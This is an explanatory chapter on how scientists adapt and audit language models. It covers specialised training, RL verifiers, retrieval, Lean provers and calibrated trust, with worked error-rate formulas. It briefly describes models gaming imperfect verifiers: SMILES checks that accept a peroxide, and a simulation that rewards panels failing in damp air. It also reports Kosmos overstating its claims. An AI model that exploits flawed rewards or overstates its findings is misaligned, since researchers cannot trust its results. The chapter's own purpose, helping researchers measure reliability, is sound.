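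Prospero scored about 40 out of 100 on 250 new questions written by experts, while its starting model scored about 30. But Radha and colleagues did not test fine-tuning alone, so it is unclear how much the 17 billion tokens contributed to the gain.

A smaller experiment in materials science does separate them. In *FrontierMat*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with a tiny model that already had some training in materials, a version of the 2026 general open model Qwen3.5. They had a larger model answer 1,044 problems using evidence from the source papers, kept its correct answers with the reasoning, and trained the tiny model to produce them without the evidence.

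On new problems of the same kind, the tiny model's score rose from 35.9% to 59.4%. On FrontierMat, a set of 330 expert-checked problems from recent research, it rose only from 18.0% to 20.5%. The two tests use different marking rules, so the gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, the gap suggests the model mainly learned to solve problems like those it was trained on.

### Reinforcement learning against a domain verifier

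Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can work in any field where a program can check the answers. Chemists often write molecules as text in a notation called SMILES. If the task is to design a molecule with two carbon atoms, six hydrogens and two oxygens, a program can count the atoms in the model's answer. It would accept OCCO, which is ethylene glycol, but also COOC, which is an explosive peroxide. The model learns whatever the program rewards, so developers have to include every property they care about in the check.

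*Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) applies this method to ether0, a 24-billion-parameter model that designs, completes and modifies molecules and plans their synthesis. Its developers alternated reinforcement learning with training the model to imitate successful behaviour. They report that reasoning models can solve chemistry questions that non-reasoning models often cannot. They did not expect ether0 to do well on inorganic crystals, because they had trained it mainly on organic molecules.

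PutnamBench is a set of 672 problems from an American undergraduate mathematics competition, written in Lean. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) includes the leaderboard for January 2026. Seed-Prover 1.5, which ByteDance trained specially to write Lean proofs, had solved 581 problems, while GPT‑5, a general model from August 2025, had solved 28. The comparison exaggerates the effect of training, because Seed-Prover could use ten GPU-days per problem and GPT‑5 made only ten tool calls.

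### Models of proteins and genomes

Biologists also train models on raw sequences instead of prose. They write a protein's amino acids as a string of letters. A *protein language model*, such as ESM‑2 or its successor ESM3, learns to predict missing letters from the others. Evo 2 learns in a similar way from DNA. Evolution has removed many harmful changes from the sequences in the databases, so a letter that the model finds improbable is more likely to do harm. A simple score for a mutation is

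$$\log\frac{p(\text{new letter})}{p(\text{original letter})}.$$

If the model gives the original amino acid a probability of 0.4 and the new one 0.01, the score is about −3.7, which suggests the substitution may be harmful. Training requires no human labels, and there are far more protein sequences than papers about them. But such a model can't explain its score or read a paper about the protein.

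To test these models, researchers compare their scores with laboratory measurements of mutated proteins. *ProtLingo* (2026) uses a large collection of such measurements called ProteinGym and reports Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of variants and $d_i$ is the difference between a variant's predicted rank and its measured rank. A perfect ranking scores 1. If a model swaps the top two of four variants, the squared differences add up to 2 and the score is 0.8.

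General models are now fairly good at protein prediction too. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (Mungall and Joachimiak, 2026) tested thirteen of them on 276 ranking tasks from a benchmark called PG-LLM. The models were given a description of each experiment but no tools. The best general model beat most specialised predictors that use only the sequence, though not the leading specialised predictor.

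In November, Mungall and Joachimiak asked models whether mutated enzymes were still active. Each enzyme had a single amino acid changed at the site where the reaction happens, or the same type of change elsewhere as a decoy. Claude Fable 5.2 called all 58 decoys active, but only three of the 58 real mutants. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, called most of both groups active, though it ran at a lower effort setting. In another test, Fable named at least one correct protein family for 39 of 45 proteins, compared with seven for Opus 4.6. General models therefore seem to have acquired much of this skill within a year, although these tests did not compare them with specialised tools or measure whether the mutants were actually inactive.

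The models' mistakes matter for research because a biologist who saw only the answers could not tell when a model had recalled a label and when it had worked from the sequence. A protein database lists two plant proteins as inactive, and every model gave the same answer, but a published experiment found both proteins active. For a bacterial enzyme called YrfG, the three strongest models gave a different answer from the database about which amino acid catalyzes the reaction, and evidence from related proteins and structural models strongly supports their answer.

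### Retrieval, tools and memory

A group can also leave the model's weights unchanged and use *retrieval*, in which software searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the prompt. Radha and colleagues tried this on their fusion questions with two models from 2026. The score of Gemma 4, a small model from Google, rose from 34.7 to about 49 with either of two retrieval systems. GPT‑5.4's score rose from 63.2 to at most 64.5, which could be chance. The larger model presumably knew most of the published physics already. Retrieval from a laboratory's private records could still help it, but Radha and colleagues did not test that.

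Retrieval also lets researchers see where a claim comes from and include a new result just by adding a document. But it can go wrong when the search returns papers that are irrelevant or contradict each other. Radha and colleagues think a physicist still has to judge whether the evidence fits together.

Tools let a model look things up or test an idea as it works. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) describe a simple program they built at Meta to connect any general model to Lean. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved 69 of 100 problems from PutnamBench when it could search Lean's library and test fragments of proofs, and 49 without those tools. Adding back any one search tool, or the tool for testing fragments, recovered most of the difference, so no single tool was essential.

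The same program gives the model a kind of memory by periodically condensing the record of the work into notes on what the model has proved, which approaches failed and which lemmas were useful. With these notes, DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap general model, solved 598 PutnamBench problems, up from 554 without them. The results also depend on how often the program summarises. In a test with Gemini 3 Flash, summarising every ten turns gave 72 solutions out of 100. Summarising after every turn gave 50, because the model kept losing its working context, and waiting up to 200 turns gave 60, probably because long records are harder to use.

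### Specialised and general models on the same tasks

Several 2026 studies compared specialised and general models on the same tests. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) used 204 astronomy olympiad problems that require a calculation or explanation rather than a multiple-choice answer. A language model graded the answers.

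| Test | Specialised model | Its general starting model | Stronger general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy, multiple choice | AstroSage 70B: 89.0% | Llama 3.1 70B (2024): 82.5% | GPT‑5.2 (late 2025): 89.4% |
| Astronomy, olympiad problems | AstroSage 70B: 33% | Llama 3.1 70B (2024): 26% | GPT‑5.5 (2026): 71% |
| Fusion physics | Prospero: about 40% | Nemotron 49B (2025): about 30% | Claude Sonnet 5 (2026): 69% |
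| Materials research (FrontierMat) | Adapted Qwen3.5 35B: 55.4% | Qwen3.5 35B (2026): 36.7% | GPT‑6 Astra (September 2026): 53.7% |

Every specialised model in the table beat the model it started from, but in three of the four tests a newer general model did as well or better. The two astronomy tests show that specialisation adds knowledge more readily than reasoning. AstroSage almost matches GPT‑5.2 on recall, but scores less than half as high as GPT‑5.5 on reasoning.

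Lama and colleagues warn that this result doesn't settle whether specialisation helps, because AstroSage started from a much weaker model than its rivals. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) has the same problem. In its tests on experimental evidence that includes images, four science-specialised models averaged 25.0% and 24 general models averaged 37.3%, but the groups also differed in size and training. These comparisons show that starting from a better model can improve performance more than specialising an older one, but not how well the best current model would perform if it were specialised.

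FrontierMat comes closest, because Chen and colleagues adapted a recent open model. The adapted model tied with GPT‑6 Astra, as the 1.7-point difference is within the margin of error. It also takes little compute to run, because it uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. But the same team built the test and the model, and about 16 of the 18.7 points the model gained came from questions with several correct options. A model scores zero on these questions if it picks even one wrong option, and the fine-tuning data included practice in similar formats. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning how to take the test, but not all of it can, because the model also gained 8.6 and 14.0 points on two public materials tests.

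In mathematics, general models have largely caught up with formal provers. OpenAI says that its unit distance result came from a general-purpose model. *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* (Shein, 2026) also reports OpenAI's claim that it had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or for searching through proof strategies. Moalla and colleagues found that GPT‑5.5, working through h1, solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems, while Seed-Prover had solved 581 by January. On a set of 100 advanced algebra problems, the specialised prover Leanstral 1.5 solved 34, while the general models DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT‑5.6 Sol solved 43 and 90 respectively.

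AxiomProver, from the start-up Axiom Math, is a specialised system that translates a problem stated in words into Lean and then proves it. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* reports that five journals have accepted papers based on its proofs, and that it sometimes solves an open problem on its own in about 24 hours. AxiomProver solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, as did GPT‑5.6 Sol through h1 at about $8 a problem, so the olympiad can't show which is better. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, welcomed OpenAI's unit distance result and described Axiom's work as "complementary, but different", with its focus on journal papers that pair a readable proof with a formal one.

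There is at least one exception. AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that combines a general model with the specially trained prover AlphaProof, proved an open Erdős problem on which h1 failed in all sixteen attempts. Those attempts used the same general model and ended when Lean timed out, so the components added in AlphaProof Nexus made some difference, but the specially trained prover was only one of them.

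Developers use mathematics for much of their reinforcement learning, so a general-purpose model may have had more practice at proofs than a small specialised prover. Models have had this much practice in few other sciences, so a general model's success in mathematics is weak evidence that it will do equally well at, say, designing alloys.

The comparisons suggest that specialisation isn't necessary in a field with plenty of public text and answers that a computer can check. It is most likely to help when the useful data are not public or are not text, as with protein sequences. A small specialised model can also be worthwhile because it is cheap or runs on a laboratory's own computers.

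### Forgetting and narrowness

A network uses the same weights for every subject, so training it on fusion papers can damage what it learned about other subjects. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Radha and colleagues saw it at an intermediate stage of their project, when the model's score on a general science test fell as it trained on more fusion text, mainly because it left more questions unanswered. Later fine-tuning on broader material restored the score.

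The usual precaution is *replay*, which mixes some general text into the specialised text. In small trials, Chen and colleagues found that without replay their model steadily got worse at Chinese, mathematics and programming. Making 10% of the training text general was too little, but 15% to 25% protected these abilities and hardly slowed the learning of materials science. They chose 20%, or about 2.2 billion of 10.9 billion tokens. The finished model still lost 2.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, although its average over six general tests rose slightly.

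An average can also hide losses within the field itself. Prospero improved on 169 of the 250 fusion questions but did worse than its starting model on 53. A physicist who switched to Prospero would find that it got some things wrong that the starting model had gotten right.

Knowledge in the weights is also hard to correct. If a new fusion experiment contradicts an older one, developers can't simply delete the old result or find out which paper led to a particular answer.

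A model's narrow knowledge may do the most harm when the aim is a foundational advance. The unit distance disproof and Aletheia's eigenweights formula both used tools from outside the problem's field. A model that had forgotten neighbouring subjects would have been less likely to find either result.

### What the literature leaves out

Because most failed projects are never published, a model trained on papers can badly overestimate how often an idea works. Suppose 50 groups try a recipe for a coating and it works for ten. If nine of the successes and one of the failures are published, nine out of ten papers will report success, although the true success rate is one in five. Radha and colleagues say that failed shots and null results are often missing from the fusion literature and may be among the most valuable data for finding gaps in knowledge.

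A literature made up mostly of successes could teach a model to expect every reasonable idea to work, and general models make mistakes consistent with this. On the FrontierMat questions with several correct options, 83% of their wrong answers included at least one outcome that the study had not found. But the test's designers wrote the wrong options to look plausible, which would lead to the same mistakes.

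A laboratory can supply some of what is missing by recording every run in a fixed form, with the planned settings, the actual instrument readings, the batch of each material and the result. Radha and colleagues complain that experimental records rarely have consistent labels and need a lot of processing before anyone can train a model on them. The reason a run failed also matters. If the furnace lost power, the result is not evidence about whether the recipe works, and a model that counts it as a failure of the recipe will learn something false.

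Unpublished results are also useful for testing models, because a model can't have memorised them. Thirteen research groups contributed 65 of the FrontierMat problems, drawing some of the problems from work they had not yet published.

Bench skill is harder to write down. A technician may pour resin more slowly on humid days without ever mentioning it, and readers of the paper will learn only that she poured it. A laboratory could film the work, log the humidity and ask her why she changed her pace. A newcomer could then test the resulting notes by following them without her help. If his panels are as good as hers, the notes are probably complete enough to give to a model or a robot. If not, filming him too and comparing the two films may show what is missing.

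### A materials group decides

Suppose a group makes carbon-fibre panels that have to stay strong in hot, damp air, and wants a model to recommend which panel to make next. The group has $60,000 to spend and 4,000 records of its own panels, two thirds of which failed. Making and testing each new panel costs $400 and takes three weeks, and the group can age 50 panels at once.

Radha and colleagues advise measuring what existing models can do before paying for more training. The group therefore sets aside 200 of its newest panels, 100 that passed and 100 that failed. (Without this balance, a model could get 67% by always predicting failure.) It asks a current general model to predict each result under four conditions. Suppose it gets these scores:

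| Documents in the prompt | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Published papers | 62% |
| The group's earlier records | 73% |
| Both | 74% |

With 200 panels, each score has a standard error of about three points. The two-point gain from published papers could easily be chance, but the 13-point gain from the group's own records probably isn't. Retrieval is also cheap. Adding 20 records of 1,500 tokens to each prompt takes 30,000 tokens, which costs 30 cents at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Five thousand questions a year would cost $1,500. The group can also give the same records to a better general model when one comes out.

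Continued pretraining makes little sense here because the group's records contain only about 6 million tokens, while Chen and colleagues used 10.9 billion, or 1,800 times as many. The computing might be affordable for a small model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, so a model like theirs, with 3 billion active parameters, needs about $2\times10^{20}$ operations. A GPU performing $2\times10^{14}$ operations a second would take about 12 days. Collecting and cleaning some two million papers would be harder, and many of them are probably already in a general model's training data.

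Fine-tuning would be reasonable if the model kept misreading the group's notation, or if the group needed a small model on its own computers. To get 1,000 good worked examples, the group would have to review about 1,450, if it kept the same share as the fusion scientists did. At 15 minutes each, that would take nine weeks of full-time work and cost roughly $22,000 at $60 an hour. The same money would pay for 54 more panels, which would also give every later model something new to learn from.

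For reinforcement learning, the group needs a verifier. If the group sets 2,000 design tasks and the model makes 16 attempts at each, the verifier must check 32,000 designs. Making a real panel for every design would cost $12.8 million and take 37 years. A computer simulation at one cent per design would cost $320, but the model would learn to produce whatever scores well in the simulation. If the simulation ignores moisture that seeps in through cut edges, training will favour designs that seem strong in the simulation but weaken in damp air.

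To see how serious this is, the group could run the simulation on all 4,000 panels in its records and check how many of the 400 it rates highest actually passed. If only half did, the simulation is too weak to train on, and the group should stay with retrieval. If 95% did, reinforcement learning is worth a small trial. The group should still build and test a few dozen of the trained model's top designs before relying on it, because training may push the model towards panels unlike any in the records.

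## Estimating how far to rely on a model

The materials group could test a model on 200 panels because it already knew which ones had passed. A researcher who uses a model every day gets claims that nobody has checked, and she has to decide which ones to check. Checking them all may take most of the time that the model saves her, but if she checks none, she may build months of work on a mistake.

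### What calibrated trust means

Engineers faced this problem with autopilots and factory controls long before language models existed. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation* defines trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow from trust. An operator may trust an automatic system but not rely on it because there is no time to switch it on.

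Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the system can do. *Over-trust* exceeds the system's abilities. In one of Lee and See's examples, the cruise ship Royal Majesty's automated navigation failed, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. *Under-trust*, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of the system's abilities. For example, some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

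A research group can observe what its members do more easily than what they feel, so it makes sense to compare reliance with reliability. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, describe a chatbot that makes a similar comparison as people use it. It calculates

$$\Delta = H - M,$$

where $H$ is an estimate of the user's trust and $M$ is an estimate of how trustworthy the system is, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A biologist who acts as if a model were right 95% of the time, when it is right 80% of the time, has a gap of 0.15, which is over-trust. A negative gap is under-trust. The chatbot ignores gaps below a threshold, which its designers can lower for riskier work.

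When Ding and colleagues tried the chatbot on hiring, financial and legal tasks, they found that the estimate $M$ started from a general benchmark score instead of evidence about the specific task. A research group could easily make the same mistake.

Lee and See also use the term *resolution* for how much a person's trust changes when the system's ability changes. A chemist who thinks every answer is about 80% likely to be right has poor resolution, even if 80% is the correct average. They use *specificity* for whether a person's trust follows the system's ability on a particular function at a particular time, or only its overall long-run performance.

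### Estimating an error rate from an audit

A researcher can measure a model's reliability by thoroughly checking a random sample of its claims. She should decide beforehand what counts as one claim and what counts as an error, such as a wrong number or a citation that does not support the sentence. The sample has to be random because claims that look odd probably contain more errors than the rest.

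Suppose she finds $k$ errors in $n$ claims. The obvious estimate is $k/n$, but this is misleading for small samples, because ten correct claims in a row do not show that a model is never wrong. A better estimate starts from a *uniform prior*, which treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible before the audit. If the true rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance of the audit's result is proportional to $\varepsilon^k(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}$. Averaging the possible rates, with this as the weight, gives

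$$\frac{\int_0^1 \varepsilon^{k+1}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^1 \varepsilon^{k}(1-\varepsilon)^{n-k}\,d\varepsilon}=\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

The result is the same as if she had checked two extra claims and found one right and one wrong. Fifty claims with three errors give an expected error rate of 4/52, or 7.7%. Ten claims with no errors give 1/12, or 8.3%, so a perfect record on ten claims is slightly less reassuring than three errors in 50.

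She may also want to know how high the error rate could plausibly be. After $n$ checks without an error, the probability that the true rate is below $u$ is $1-(1-u)^{n+1}$. Setting this probability to 95% and solving for $u$ gives an upper bound, which is close to $3/n$ for large $n$.

| Checks, all without an error | Expected error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3% | 24% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 5.7% |
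| 100 | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.07% | 0.2% |

These figures assume that errors occur independently. If 100 claims come from ten analyses, and a fault in an analysis would spoil every claim based on it, the researcher has effectively checked only about ten independent claims. The upper bound is then closer to 24% than 3%. She can avoid this problem by taking each claim from a different analysis.

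### When to skip a check

Suppose a check takes $c$ hours and always finds an error if there is one. If she misses a wrong claim, she loses $L$ hours of later work. Skipping the check costs her $\varepsilon L$ hours on average, and doing it costs $c$ hours. She should therefore skip it when

$$\varepsilon < \frac{c}{L}.$$

For a 2-hour check and a 100-hour loss, the limit is 2%. According to the table, she needs about 150 checks that find no errors to be 95% sure that the model's error rate is below that. If one of the checks finds an error, she needs about 235 in total.

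A researcher who only wants to minimize her average loss on the next claim could stop sooner, after 49 checks that find no errors, when the expected error rate falls below 2%. If she expects hundreds more claims of the same kind, it is worth doing another hundred checks to find out whether the first 49 found no errors by luck.

An audit of 150 claims takes 300 hours, but if the group would have checked those claims anyway, the only extra work is writing down the results. A group that gets only 40 such claims a year should just keep checking them, because the audit would take almost four years and the group would probably be using a different model by then.

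Trusting a model too much or too little wastes researchers' time. If checking 100 claims takes 200 hours and the true error rate is 5%, a researcher who checks nothing loses about 500 hours to mistakes, 300 more than she would have spent checking everything. If the error rate is 0.5%, she would lose only 50 hours by checking nothing, so a colleague who checks everything wastes 150 hours.

Real checks miss some errors. If a check finds only 80% of them, an audited error rate of 2% means a true rate of 2.5%. The rule for skipping checks still works with the audited rate, because a check saves time only when it finds an error. But some errors remain even in claims the researcher has checked, especially if the model conceals them.

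The limit applies to each claim separately, and a paper may depend on many. If a paper relies on 50 independent claims, each with a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is $0.98^{50}$, or 36%. Raising that to 95% would require an error rate of about 0.1%. If one wrong claim would ruin a paper that took 1,000 hours, the limit for a 2-hour check drops to 0.2%, and showing that a model meets it takes about 1,500 checks with no errors. Few groups will ever have a record that long, so they should check every claim that would ruin the paper if it were wrong.

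### Records for each type of task

Kosmos, an AI scientist from Edison Scientific, shows how much reliability can vary within one system. A scientist gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and its agents analyse the data and search the literature for up to 12 hours. In an average run, they execute 42,000 lines of code and read 1,500 papers.

In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) measured the AI system's accuracy by giving expert scientists 102 statements from three of its reports. The experts checked each statement with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, but the share varied greatly by type of statement. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages, and the last two columns use the uniform prior.

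| Type of statement | Accurate | Expected error rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) | 16% | 8–26% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | 20% | 8–36% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | 43% | 23–64% |

A researcher who relied on the overall figure of 79.4% would over-trust the interpretations by more than 21 percentage points and slightly under-trust the data analysis. The difference between data analysis and literature could easily be due to chance, but interpretation is probably worse than either.

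One of Kosmos's studies illustrates the difference, using data from an experiment in which cooling protected the brains of mice from injury. Kosmos's estimates of how 15 chemicals had changed in the cooled brains were almost identical to the human team's. It then argued that the brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, rather than making new ones. But the experiment measured only how much of each chemical was present, not how fast the brains were making it, so the data couldn't rule out new production. Mitchener and colleagues say that Kosmos tends to make claims that are too strong and to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

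How long a check takes also depends on the type of claim. To estimate how much work Kosmos does, Mitchener and colleagues assume that an expert needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do a data analysis. At the error rates in the table, checking a literature claim is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than 75 minutes, while the threshold for a data analysis is about 13 hours. A researcher with limited time should therefore look up nearly all the citations and repeat analyses only for results she plans to build on.

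These numbers come from Edison's own evaluation of a 2025 system, and "accurate" means only that an expert agreed. They are a reason to keep separate records but can't replace a group's own audit. The evaluation also did not measure whether Kosmos had chosen the most informative analyses, so a statement rated accurate may still be useless.

A track record also becomes less useful when the topic or the model changes. Kosmos has worked on mouse brains and solar cells, but a good record on one is weak evidence about the other. A new version of a model can be better on average but worse at the task a group cares about. Prospero, the fusion model, scored higher overall than the model it started from but did worse on 53 of 250 questions.

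A group can allow for this by counting each check of the old version as a fraction of a check of the new one. If it has 150 clean checks of the old version and counts each as a fifth, it has the equivalent of 30. The expected error rate rises from 0.7% to 3.1% and the upper bound from 2% to 9%, so the group has to start checking again. No formula gives the right fraction, but the group can get some idea by putting the audited questions to the new version, which is quick because it already has the answers. If the group has published those answers, the new version may have been trained on them.

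Checking every claim for a short time after a change finds problems faster than occasional spot checks. Suppose an update raises the error rate to 10%. If the group checks its next 30 claims, it has a 96% chance of finding at least one error. If it checks one claim in ten, it will get through 100 claims on average, about ten of them wrong, before finding the first error.

### Testing a model's stated confidence

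An error rate does not tell a researcher which claims are wrong. Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, set a stricter standard: a person with perfectly calibrated trust can tell in each case whether the AI is right. They measure poor calibration by how much less reward a team earns than it would by always making the best decision. They also built software that uses the details of each case and the results of earlier ones to learn whose opinion to follow. On data from three earlier studies, its choices earned 10% to 38% more reward than the original decisions, but nobody has yet used it while making real decisions.

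A model's confidence in each answer could help in the same way. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) lists three ways to obtain it. A researcher can ask the model for a percentage, use the probabilities it assigned to its words, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. All three can mislead. Word probabilities partly measure uncertainty about phrasing, and a model that misreads a question may misread it the same way every time.

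To test the confidence scores, the researcher records one for each claim before checking it. She then groups claims with similar scores and compares the average score in each group with the share that turned out to be right. Here is an invented example with 200 claims:

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 84 (84%) | 11 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 (70%) | 10 points |
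| 60% | 40 | 22 (55%) | 5 points |

The model is overconfident. If $n_b$ of the $N$ claims are in group $b$, with average stated confidence $s_b$ and share right $r_b$, the average gap is

$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,|s_b-r_b| = 0.5\times 11 + 0.3\times 10 + 0.2\times 5 = 9.5 \text{ points}.$$

The 11-point gap in the top group is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 5-point gap in the bottom group could be.

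Scores can have a small average gap and still not help anyone decide what to check, a problem Lee and See call poor resolution. Overall, 74% of these claims were right, so a model that gave every claim a score of 74% would have no gap. To measure resolution, the researcher can pair each right claim with each wrong one and count how often the right claim has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give 50%, and this model gets 65%, so its confidence is somewhat informative even though the percentages are too high.

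She can then use the audited error rates in place of the stated ones. Suppose a check takes two hours and a mistake wastes ten, so the limit for skipping a check is an error rate of 20%. With the uniform prior, the expected error rate is 17% in the top group, 31% in the middle and 45% in the bottom. She should therefore skip checks on the top group, where claims have a score of 95%, and check all the others. The stated error rate for the top group is only 5%. If a mistake wasted 20 hours, the limit would be 10%, and relying on the stated rate would lead her to skip checks that she should do.

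As with error rates, she needs to repeat the test for each type of task and each new version of the model.

### Whether displaying uncertainty makes people check more carefully

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether people make better decisions when they can see a model's uncertainty. They recruited 275 people who had university degrees but did not work in medicine to answer eight difficult medical questions each, and analysed the 192 who passed the screening and attention checks. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT‑4o mini, a small 2024 model, half of which were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

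A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words with the highest model uncertainty. None of these displays significantly improved participants' accuracy. Those who saw no uncertainty information were right 66% of the time, compared with 62% to 65% for the other groups.

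Some uncertainty displays changed people's behaviour in ways their designers would not have wanted. Word-level shading raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Scores for each step made people less likely to check outside sources. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% with no uncertainty display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants felt they could judge the answer from the display alone.

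The scores may be part of the problem, because the team deliberately did not select answers with well-calibrated ones. It wanted to reflect the overconfidence of real models. The participants were also working outside their own field, so experts working within theirs, with audited scores, might do better. But good scores may not be enough. Henrique and Santos cite a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which displaying an AI's confidence improved people's trust calibration but not their performance.

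It might work better to decide in advance which scores require a check. In the invented example, the group's software could block any claim scoring below 95% from the shared notes until someone had checked it. People would then not have to decide from a coloured display each time whether to check a claim. None of these studies tested such a rule, so a group that adopts one would need to measure whether it reduces errors.

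### How researchers decide in practice

Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, asked 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, to think aloud as they used AI tools to explore papers and develop research questions. Eleven had to keep rebuilding their trust in the tools by checking them. Seven complained that the tools sounded equally confident whether or not a clear answer existed. One neuroscientist described a real citation that had no connection to the claim, an error that a search for invented references would miss.

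The participants had several ways of coping:

- All 15 used signs of credibility, such as an author's reputation or the number of citations. These say something about the paper but not about whether the model has summarised it correctly.
- Ten kept AI to low-stakes tasks, such as getting a general overview of a field.
- Eight checked names, dates and citations by hand, often rechecking the same details.

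It makes sense for a researcher with no record of a model's performance to keep to low-stakes tasks, because this keeps the loss $L$ small. But she then never learns how reliable the model is at harder work, so she may keep under-trusting it long after it has improved. She could give the model harder tasks alongside her own work and compare the results before relying on them.

Participants also judged AI output by comparing it with their own experience. One looked at the number of data points and the error bars in a plot, and asked whether they seemed better or worse than in her own projects. This may work well for experts, but a new student lacks that experience. A group's shared audit record would give the student better evidence than an impression.

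A person's general attitude towards machines does not reliably predict how carefully they check them. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53% of its failures, while those who scored low caught 19%.

*Introducing Anthropic Interviewer* (Anthropic, 2025) reports similar concerns in a larger group of 125 scientists. Trust and reliability were the main barrier to using AI in 79% of the interviews. The scientists wanted help with hypotheses and experiments but mostly used AI for literature reviews, code and writing. One mathematician said that, with the time spent verifying the output, the work took about as long as it had without AI.

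The mathematician's complaint is more about how long checking takes than how often the model is wrong. Suppose a task takes $w$ hours by hand, checking the model's answer takes $c$ hours, and the answer is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. If she checks every answer and redoes the task by hand whenever the answer is wrong, she spends $c+\varepsilon w$ hours on average. For a ten-hour task and a model that is wrong 20% of the time, a two-hour check brings the average to four hours, six fewer than working by hand. A nine-hour check brings it to 11 hours, so she would do better to work alone. A more accurate model would not help much in the second case unless it was good enough for her to skip some checks. A faster check, such as a Lean proof of a statement she trusts, would help immediately.

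A chemical engineer told Anthropic that AI changed its answer depending on how people phrased the question. A researcher can test for this by asking again in a way that implies the opposite answer. If the answer changes, the claim needs an outside check.

The interviews have some weaknesses as evidence. Claude conducted them, each lasted only 10 to 15 minutes, and Anthropic recruited the scientists through crowdworking platforms. They also predate the models of 2026, so some of the distrust may be out of date. Because the interviews measured opinions and not how often the tools were wrong, they do not show how much of the distrust was justified at the time.

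### Decisions that an audit cannot score

*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) argues that researchers apply trust calibration too widely. Calibration works when someone can say whether an output was correct, the standard of correctness stays the same, and people already know their goals and options, but many decisions don't meet these conditions.

In their example, a hiker reaches a fork in the path as a storm approaches. An AI tool correctly says that the left path is shorter, and the hiker takes it. But that path has no trees to shelter it from the rain, and the hiker slips on the wet ground and is injured. The hiker was right to believe the tool, but shelter mattered more than the length of the path.

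Choosing a research project can go wrong in the same way. A model may report correctly that nobody has studied a certain alloy, and a group may spend a year on it before realising that nobody needs it. Benk and Sokol point out that an AI system may also change its user's preferences. After months with a model, a researcher may like its suggestions partly because it has shaped her taste, which makes her approval poor evidence that they are good.

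The audit formulas apply only to claims that someone can mark right or wrong, which excludes a statement like "this is the most promising direction". But a group can often check parts of such a judgment. It can find out whether anyone has published the experiment, whether its instruments can detect the expected effect, and whether a pilot study gives the result the model predicted. It can keep a record for each kind of claim, including predictions that take a year to test.

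The importance of the result is harder to score. Benk and Sokol note that people can deal with uncertainty in ways other than delegating a decision, such as taking small steps. If a model recommended an unfamiliar type of panel to the materials group, the group could make five for $2,000 and show the results to the engineers who might use the panels before spending $20,000 on a full batch of 50.

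## Honesty, confidentiality and responsibility in a research team

A researcher can learn from an audit how often a model's claims are wrong, but a low error rate doesn't guarantee the other things she expects of a colleague. When she builds on his result, she assumes that he did the work he describes and would have told her if it had failed. She also expects him to keep her unpublished ideas to himself, and to answer for his part of their paper if someone finds a mistake in it.

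### Knowing things through other people

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that scientists can't do without this kind of trust. One of his examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone because it took more years of work and more kinds of expertise than one person has. Each author therefore relies on the others' reports for most of the evidence. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig says that such a report is a good reason to believe something only if the person making it is competent, careful, truthful and aware of the limits of their own knowledge. He concluded that people can know things partly because of other people's character, since otherwise nobody would know the result of the experiment.

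Research depends on the character of researchers even with refereeing and replication. Referees usually take the reported data as given, other groups repeat few experiments, and a reader who cites a replication trusts whoever did it.

Philosophers often distinguish trust from reliance. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier describes trust as reliance on another person's goodwill. She contrasts this with Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who could use his regular habits as a clock. They were relying only on his routine, so if he had overslept, he might have disappointed them but would not have betrayed them.

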